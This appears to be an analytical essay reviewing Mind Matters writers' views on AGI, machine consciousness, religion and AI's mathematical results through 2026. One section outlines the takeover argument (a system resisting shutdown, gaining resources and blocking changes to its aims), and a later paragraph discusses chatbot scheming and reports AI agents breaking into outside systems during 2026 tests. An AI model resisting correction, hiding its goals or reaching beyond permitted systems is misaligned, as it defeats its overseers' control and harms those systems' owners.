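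Biles finds this persuasive, but he puts "religious" in quotation marks because orthodox Christians would distrust transhumanism. He quotes Wesley J. Smith's contrast between an immortality that people achieve and a salvation that God grants in mercy. In 1962 the Vatican's doctrinal office warned Catholics about serious errors in Teilhard's works, which gives Biles some support. But some believers combine Christianity with transhumanism, and there is a Christian Transhumanist Association.

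Some atheists also compare enthusiasm for AGI to religion. In April 2024 Fortune reported that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, found other executives' fascination with AI outsmarting humans "very religious". Mensch said that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI.

The comparison may explain why some people accept predictions about AGI too easily, which is a good reason to check the predictions, but it does not make them false. People told sacred stories about human flight long before anyone built an airplane. Dembski does ask whether AGI would stop being an idol if somebody built it and it surpassed people at everything, but he sets the question aside because he thinks the evidence gives no reason to take it seriously. Biles has less need to answer it, because people could worship a machine that worked.

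He ends by suggesting that AI's greatest threat may be "our own over-reliance" on it rather than its sophistication. He treats these as alternatives, but they can add to each other. The more capable a system is, the more decisions people will be tempted to leave to it, and the harder those decisions will be to take back if something goes wrong.

### Sutskever's "slightly conscious" networks

In October 2023 Biles wrote about machine consciousness in Mind Matters' *So AI is “Slightly Conscious” Now?*. He reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had tweeted "this week" that "large neural networks are slightly conscious". Sutskever had actually posted the tweet in February 2022, and it began with the words "it may be that today's". By leaving them out, Biles turned a speculation into an assertion. The Futurism story he was quoting had kept the hedge in its headline, with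 the words "May Already Be Conscious" about advanced AI.

The article also misnames Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google dismissed in 2022 after he said that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient, as Jason Lemoine. Marks had interviewed him on the Mind Matters podcast in March 2023, in *Blake Lemoine and the LaMDA Question* (2023). The name and the date do not affect Biles's reasoning, but the missing "it may be" does, because he was accusing AI researchers of claiming too much.

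Biles first bases his argument on Marks's view that computers differ in kind from human minds. He then calls the dispute a question of worldview, asking whether Sutskever thinks human beings are computational or embodied souls. He recommends *Minding the Brain* and quotes an article by Menuge to show that materialism is not the only choice.

Menuge argues that neuroscience implicitly depends on dualism. A scientist who looks for the brain activity that goes with pain must already know that pain exists, and people know this from feeling it, not from brain scans. He adds an argument from the philosopher Richard Swinburne against epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects. Scientists need people's reports to study experiences, and those reports are good evidence only if the experiences help cause them.

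These are good arguments against anyone who thinks that pain does not exist or has no effects, but neither is about computers. Most materialists accept that pain exists and has effects. They hold that it is a process in the brain, which the sufferer knows by feeling it and scientists know by measuring it, much as people knew water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it was H₂O.

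The choice between worldviews also doesn't settle whether a machine could be conscious. John Searle, who devised the Chinese Room, rejected the soul and held that the mind is a biological product of the brain, but he agreed with Biles that no computer could have a mind just by running a program. David Chalmers rejects the materialist view that consciousness reduces to brain function, but he disagrees with Biles and argues that a silicon system organized like a brain would be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, the procedure Joe Allen mocked. If the patient's experience gradually faded, the patient would still insist that nothing had changed, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind.

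Biles also says that only a minority believe AI "could ever become actually 'intelligent'". He cites no survey, and the surveys from that period contradict him. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060.

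Biles may have meant consciousness, since the rest of the article is about it. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers about AI consciousness for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The researchers' median estimates were a 1% chance that an AI with subjective experience already existed, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034, a 70% chance by 2100 and a 10% chance that none ever would.

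Biles was therefore right that few experts would have agreed with Sutskever about the systems of the time, but wrong about "ever". Researchers who build AI have no special knowledge of consciousness, so the second survey is better evidence of what they believe than of what will happen. Philosophers, who study the question more directly, were more divided. In a 2020 survey of the profession, about 39% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, a larger share than rejected it.

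### The poll against superintelligence

Shortly before the article on Sutskever, Mind Matters published one by Biles about a poll that Samuel had reported in Vox. The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll from YouGov, which questioned 1,118 Americans. Biles gives no figures, but Samuel reported that 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence.

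Biles took from Samuel the idea of "solutionism", the belief that technical progress can solve every problem, including moral ones. He adds that the large technology companies that control this progress rarely have their customers' interests at heart, and gives Meta as an example. He says Meta knew that Instagram was harming adolescents, particularly girls, but kept its business model because it worked so well. He is relying on internal research that a former employee leaked in 2021. Meta says the press misread that research.

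Biles concludes that AI has limits and that its promoters have oversold it, but that it will still change the economy, jobs, worship and how people seek help with their mental health. He suggests that society should perhaps slow down "a little bit". This is much milder than the view of most poll respondents, who wanted the government to stop superintelligence from being built at all. The passage Biles quotes from Samuel also mentions possible human extinction, which Biles does not discuss.

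His colleagues had treated the subject similarly in the spring of 2023, when more than 1,000 technologists and scientists called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mind Matters' unsigned report *Elon Musk to AI Labs* (2023) was sympathetic and pointed out that the signers were ambitious innovators, not Luddites. It also quoted The New York Times on their different motives. Some feared that AI could destroy humanity, while others, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, worried more about disinformation and about people relying on chatbots for medical and emotional advice. Biles's reasons for caution are closer to Marcus's.

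### Why the doom argument does not need a conscious machine

In July 2024 Biles was a guest on For Humanity, the journalist John Sherman's podcast about the danger of human extinction from AI. They talked for an hour about AGI, religion and social media, according to Mind Matters' *Biles Appears on AI Risk Podcast*. In the announcement, Mind Matters asks how people can hold on to human exceptionalism while futurists promote AI as the technology that must shape society. Sherman's concern is extinction, which someone can share while accepting everything Biles believes about the soul.

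Proponents of the doom argument start from what intelligence lets people do. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking observed that humans, unlike chimpanzees, go to the moon, and that humans control the planet because intelligence lets them achieve their goals. The guest saw no reason for machines to stop at the human level. The brain is small and runs on 20 watts, whereas engineers can give a computer more speed and memory and copy its programs easily.

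The next step in the argument is that a system trained to behave as its developers want in the situations they test may have learned to pursue something slightly different. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the argument widely known, pointed out that for almost any goal, a system usually has a better chance of succeeding if it keeps running, gains more resources and stops people from changing its aims. A machine much more capable than its makers might therefore take control from them without hating them or feeling anything at all. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom DT Next profiled as a central figure in the history of AI, thinks such a machine would kill everyone on Earth.

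Consciousness plays no part in any of these steps. A chess program reliably beats its human opponent without any experience of wanting to win. In *AI as Refashioned Religion*, Biles describes the fear as being that AI's programming might go wrong or, "worse", that AI might become "self-determining and sentient". The first version is much closer to what proponents believe. In the October article, Biles quotes Sutskever's warning that AGI could make "infinitely stable dictatorships" possible, and a dictator would not need conscious software for that.

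Biles could reply that a machine without consciousness will never be capable enough to be dangerous. That would answer the argument, but he would need evidence that understanding or planning at a human level requires experience, and he offers none beyond Marks's word. His view of machines also makes the danger worse in one respect. If AI replaced humanity and no machine could feel anything, nobody would be left to enjoy what the machines built, a future Bostrom compared to "a Disneyland without children".

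The argument has weaknesses unrelated to consciousness. Progress might stall short of superintelligence, or developers might learn to give machines the goals they intend. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5%, which is far below Yudkowsky's estimate but not negligible. Biles's doubts about AGI bear on the first possibility, and if the technology is a long way off, there is more time to make it safe.

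His distrust of the companies matters more. The doom argument is much more worrying if the people building AI would carry on after seeing signs of danger, and by his account Meta did something like that for profit. But the same distrust can lead people to dismiss the warnings. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* discusses an essay by the digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan, who finds it suspicious that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. That suspicion is reasonable about Altman, who said it might be only "a few thousand days" away, according to Salim (2024) in *What is AI superintelligence?*. It fits Geoffrey Hinton less well. A pioneer of neural networks, he left Google in May 2023 and began to warn about the technology he had helped to create. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer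 Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

Biles's support for caution puts him on the same side as many people who fear extinction, at least for a while. But he does not say which systems developers should slow down, for how long, or who should enforce the slowdown. A short delay in releasing chatbots might help with the harms he writes about most, those to students and lonely people. It would do little to reduce the danger Yudkowsky describes unless developers used the time to learn how to control what they were building.

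## The coverage since 2025 and the advance of AI

While AI was starting to solve famous mathematical problems, Biles was writing mostly about its effects on ordinary life. None of the articles Mind Matters lists under his name from autumn 2025 to mid-2026 has AGI or superintelligence in the title. His subjects included the fake explicit images people were making with the chatbot Grok and complaints that Meta ignored dangers to children.

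He was already writing about students and ChatGPT in 2022, so the change is in the proportion of such coverage. It may reflect the news more than his opinions. He writes weekly on "trending news in technology and culture", according to his author note, and by 2026 much of that news was about AI that people were using at work and school.

### Biles on everyday AI

In *New ChatGPT Ads Assume People Can't Think for Themselves* (2025), Biles objected to advertisements in which ChatGPT plans a workout, a recipe or a weekend trip with a sister. He thinks people should know a sister well enough to work out what she would like. He also criticized Altman for telling the television host Jimmy Fallon that ChatGPT had been vital to raising his son. Biles accepts that AI is useful in some areas, but he fears that people who rely on it too much will be unable to function without it, a concern he had already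 raised in 2023. The argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, because a chatbot that always planned the perfect trip would give people even less reason to think about what their sisters enjoy.

He does not dismiss the technology either. When Time magazine named several AI executives its "Person of the Year", he wrote in *AI Developers Named Time’s “Person of the Year”* (2025) that few people would dispute its impact. The article also quotes a new lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a man's paranoia before he killed his mother.

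He was less careful with figures in *AI Data Centers Are Using Water, and Lots of It* (2025). He wrote that, according to a new study, AI data centers pollute more in a year than New York City does. The report he quoted from The Verge, a technology news site, put AI's carbon pollution at as much as the city's, not more. As with Sutskever's tweet, he overstated his source's claim.

That article also contains the nearest thing to a forecast in his recent work, a suggestion that 2026 might bring "a collective kind of reckoning with AI's real uses and limits", with the most resistance in the arts and humanities. His articles over the next few months gave some evidence of resistance. *Are Young People Getting Tired of AI?* (2026) discussed teenagers who had told The Wall Street Journal's Julie Jargon that they were cutting back on chatbots. Some feared being accused of cheating, and others worried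 about the environment or their own mental health. Jargon was wary of calling this a trend, since about two-thirds of teenagers use chatbots, but Biles concluded that "many young people" were starting to set boundaries.

In May he wrote *AI Got Booed Off the Stage* (2026), about graduates who jeered at commencement speakers for praising AI. He quoted a Gallup poll in which 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 said it was a good time to find a job locally, down from 75% in 2022. He also wondered whether young people were longing for a simpler life, as he does, having often wished he had never opened a social media account. His suggestion about a simpler life is a guess, and the job figures explain the booing at least as well.

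So he was right to expect a backlash. But AI passed several limits that year that people had thought it would not reach for a long time, so a reckoning with AI's limits is a poor description of the year.

Biles wrote about the soul again in March, in *What is Meta Up To?* (2026). He reported on Meta's recent purchase of Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI programs talk to one another, and on new AI tools from Anthropic, and wondered which jobs such programs would make obsolete. He also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had admitted he was unsure whether the company's models were conscious. Biles responded by wagering that no computer system can generate a soul, and added that human creativity "isn't so easily replicable". This is a much milder claim than Marks's, because it implies only that creativity is hard to copy, not that copying it is impossible.

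### How far away is AGI?

Other Mind Matters contributors kept writing about AGI directly. In August 2025, after OpenAI's messy release of GPT-5, one asked whether AI had "just plateaued". Another revisited a 2016 essay that called AI mere automation, and thought its argument had aged better than expected. That winter, a contributor declared that the generative AI bubble had begun to pop. A crash in share prices would be weak evidence of what the technology can do, just as the dot-com crash of 2000 was weak evidence of what the internet could do.

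The suggestion of a plateau was wrong. Fortune (2026) traced a run of mathematical results that began in mid-2025, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. By July the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to settle another well-known problem, the Jacobian conjecture.

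Donald Wunsch, an engineer who published a paper with Marks in 1992, considers AGI by 2030 very unlikely. Marks interviewed him on the Mind Matters podcast about his article in an IEEE magazine, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Nowhere Near, Artificial Specific Stupidity Is Already Here". As the title suggests, Wunsch is more concerned with the mistakes of existing systems than with hypothetical ones. The date in his forecast is still several years away. The forecast doesn't depend on computers having a limit in principle, so he could be right about 2030 even if Marks is wrong about what computers can ever do.

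Altman went to the other extreme on July 25, 2026, when he told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, disagreed in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They used the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition, in which the singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control them.

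Riemer and Peter argue that today's systems do neither. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these stay fixed while the model runs. Making the model smarter takes another training run, which people have to start. Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that humans and machines are moving up a single scale of intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

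Riemer and Peter are right about weights, but a model can speed up progress without altering itself if it can help engineers build its successor. They accept that models already generate training data and write some of the code around them. Their better point is that people still start and direct this work. That is a good reason to reject Altman's claim on Vinge's definition, but it gives less assurance about how long people will remain in charge.

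A contributor to Mind Matters complained of a related weakness, that a language model may answer a question and then contradict itself seconds later. The contributor took this as proof that the models are unintelligent, which goes too far, since intelligent people contradict themselves too. Still, a system that often contradicted itself on easy questions would be a poor match for human ability, however good it was at mathematics. Inconsistency is a reason to doubt claims that AGI has arrived, but not proof that the models will never become more reliable.

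In 2025, O'Leary asked in Mind Matters whether chatbots can scheme against people, as some researchers had reported. She concluded that they can't, adding that "we sometimes see what we need to believe". If she means that a chatbot has no conscious intention to deceive, nothing it does could prove her wrong. But safety researchers use "scheming" to describe behavior, such as pursuing a goal while hiding it from the developers. Her article describes how someone in the industry asked ChatGPT about this, which is a poor test because an honest system and a deceptive one would both deny scheming. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, which Riemer and Peter discuss. Such agents can therefore do harm even if no one settles whether they are conscious.

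### The mathematical test of creativity

*Is AI Truly Creative?*, published by Mind Matters in August 2025, proposed an unusually clear test of whether AI can create. AI would have to solve, without human guidance, a mathematical problem that people had long failed to solve. If it did, the article said, skeptics would have to acknowledge that AI was creative "in the fullest, most undeniable sense". The article listed four suitable problems, including Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. It also gave examples of human creativity that met the standard, such as Hannah Cairo's disproof, at 17, of a 40-year-old conjecture.

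Nine months later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture, which was twice as old. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, which gives three pairs. Four can form a rhombus made of two such triangles, which gives five. Erdős believed he knew roughly how fast the maximum grows with the number of points, and the model showed that it grows faster.

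Marks responded in *What AI Has and Hasn't Solved Recently in Math* (2026), calling the achievement "jaw-dropping", especially since OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. He also pointed out that the exact maximum is still unknown. But Cairo's achievement was also a disproof of a conjecture, and Marks did not dispute that the model had worked autonomously. By the standard of August 2025, the model had already shown creativity.

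Marks applied a different standard, distinguishing "horizontal" innovation, which combines existing ideas, from "vertical" innovation, which adds something wholly new. He counts Robert Kearns's intermittent windshield wiper, inspired by the blink of an eyelid, as horizontal, and Newton's calculus and Claude Shannon's information theory as vertical. He judged the OpenAI result horizontal because the model applied known methods from another branch of mathematics to a problem in geometry. He promised to credit AI with vertical innovation when it has "the equivalent of a true flash of genius".

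It is hard to see how a machine could meet this condition, because a flash of genius depends partly on how a discovery feels to the person who makes it, and nobody can observe that in a computer. Newton and Shannon are also demanding examples. Almost no one founds a field as they did, so failing to do so doesn't distinguish machines from people.

Georgios Mappouras, a Silicon Valley engineer, thought Marks had conceded too much. In *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs* (2026), he argued that AI produces new results but not new methods. He counts only new methods, such as public-key cryptography, as innovation. A chess program can surprise grandmasters, but people devised its method of searching through possible moves and discarding the bad ones. He thinks language models likewise search a space that people designed.

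By that reasoning, few mathematicians innovate either. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem without inventing a new way for brains to learn. A search can also produce a method. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous method from 1969 requires. Mappouras could answer that this isn't "fundamentally" new, but he would then need to say how new a method has to be to count.

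The results of autumn 2026 were much bigger. On September 8 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The agents showed that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds. In November a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI. The hypothesis was on the August 2025 list, and Marks had named it again in September 2026 when he said that no AI would solve such a problem without human intervention.

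Whether he was wrong depends on what counts as intervention. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and noted that OpenAI itself credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

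The method's origin is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their approach. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck agreed that the methods were similar but denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied some of the crucial direction for the proof.

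Marks can therefore say that nobody has met his exact condition. But besides setting a condition, the August 2025 article said that AI could scan data, check special cases and search through possibilities, while the "conceptual leap" still came from a human mind. That division of labor is now very hard to defend. Dembski's claim that neural networks can't produce anything fundamentally new looks weaker too, unless he would deny that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new.

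It isn't clear whether Mind Matters has responded to the autumn results, but other skeptics have. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had bet in September 2025 that AI would be involved if anyone solved the Riemann hypothesis soon. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) writes that less than a week after news of the proof, a fellow researcher told him AI still isn't creative because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström rightly calls this moving the goalposts, although asking good questions is a real part of mathematics. Yates (2026) makes better use of the same idea in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, arguing that the profession should rethink how it judges which questions and answers matter and put people back at the center.

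Skeptics also have a point about understanding. Mathematicians told NPR that the Navier–Stokes solution wasn't teaching them much (Brumfiel, 2026, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*), which fits the view that a computer can reach the right answer without grasping why it is right. But this is evidence more about the mathematicians' understanding than about the machine's. Experts needed several years to absorb Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and nobody concluded that Perelman had not understood it.

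### Consciousness and the soul

None of these results can test the claim that creativity requires freedom, which a Mind Matters article took from the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev. Anyone who defines creativity this way can accept every new proof and still deny that a machine created it. The results also cannot test claims about consciousness, since a system might prove theorems without feeling anything.

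The outlet's reaction to Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist and atheist, shows how little the two sides can learn from a chatbot's performance. In 2026 Dawkins concluded that a chatbot was conscious. Mind Matters responded that, if this is where a purely material account of consciousness leads, "it is a strong argument for the opposite view". But one materialist's mistake, if he made one, doesn't refute materialism. Riemer and Peter also deny that today's AI has a mind, for reasons that have nothing to do with a soul. They point out that a model has no body, no needs and no stake in anything, and that people fall for an illusion because the model talks as they do.

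That illusion is a good reason to distrust what chatbots say about their own feelings. Developers train them on so much human writing that they would probably describe feelings convincingly whether or not they had any. A denial would be no more informative, since developers can train a model to give one.

Another Mind Matters article argues that AI can never become human because it needs physical hardware and the mind does not. Materialists reject the premise that the mind needs no hardware, and a faster or more reliable computer would not settle the disagreement. Biles's wager is also hard to settle, because he doesn't say how anyone could tell a computer with a soul from one without.
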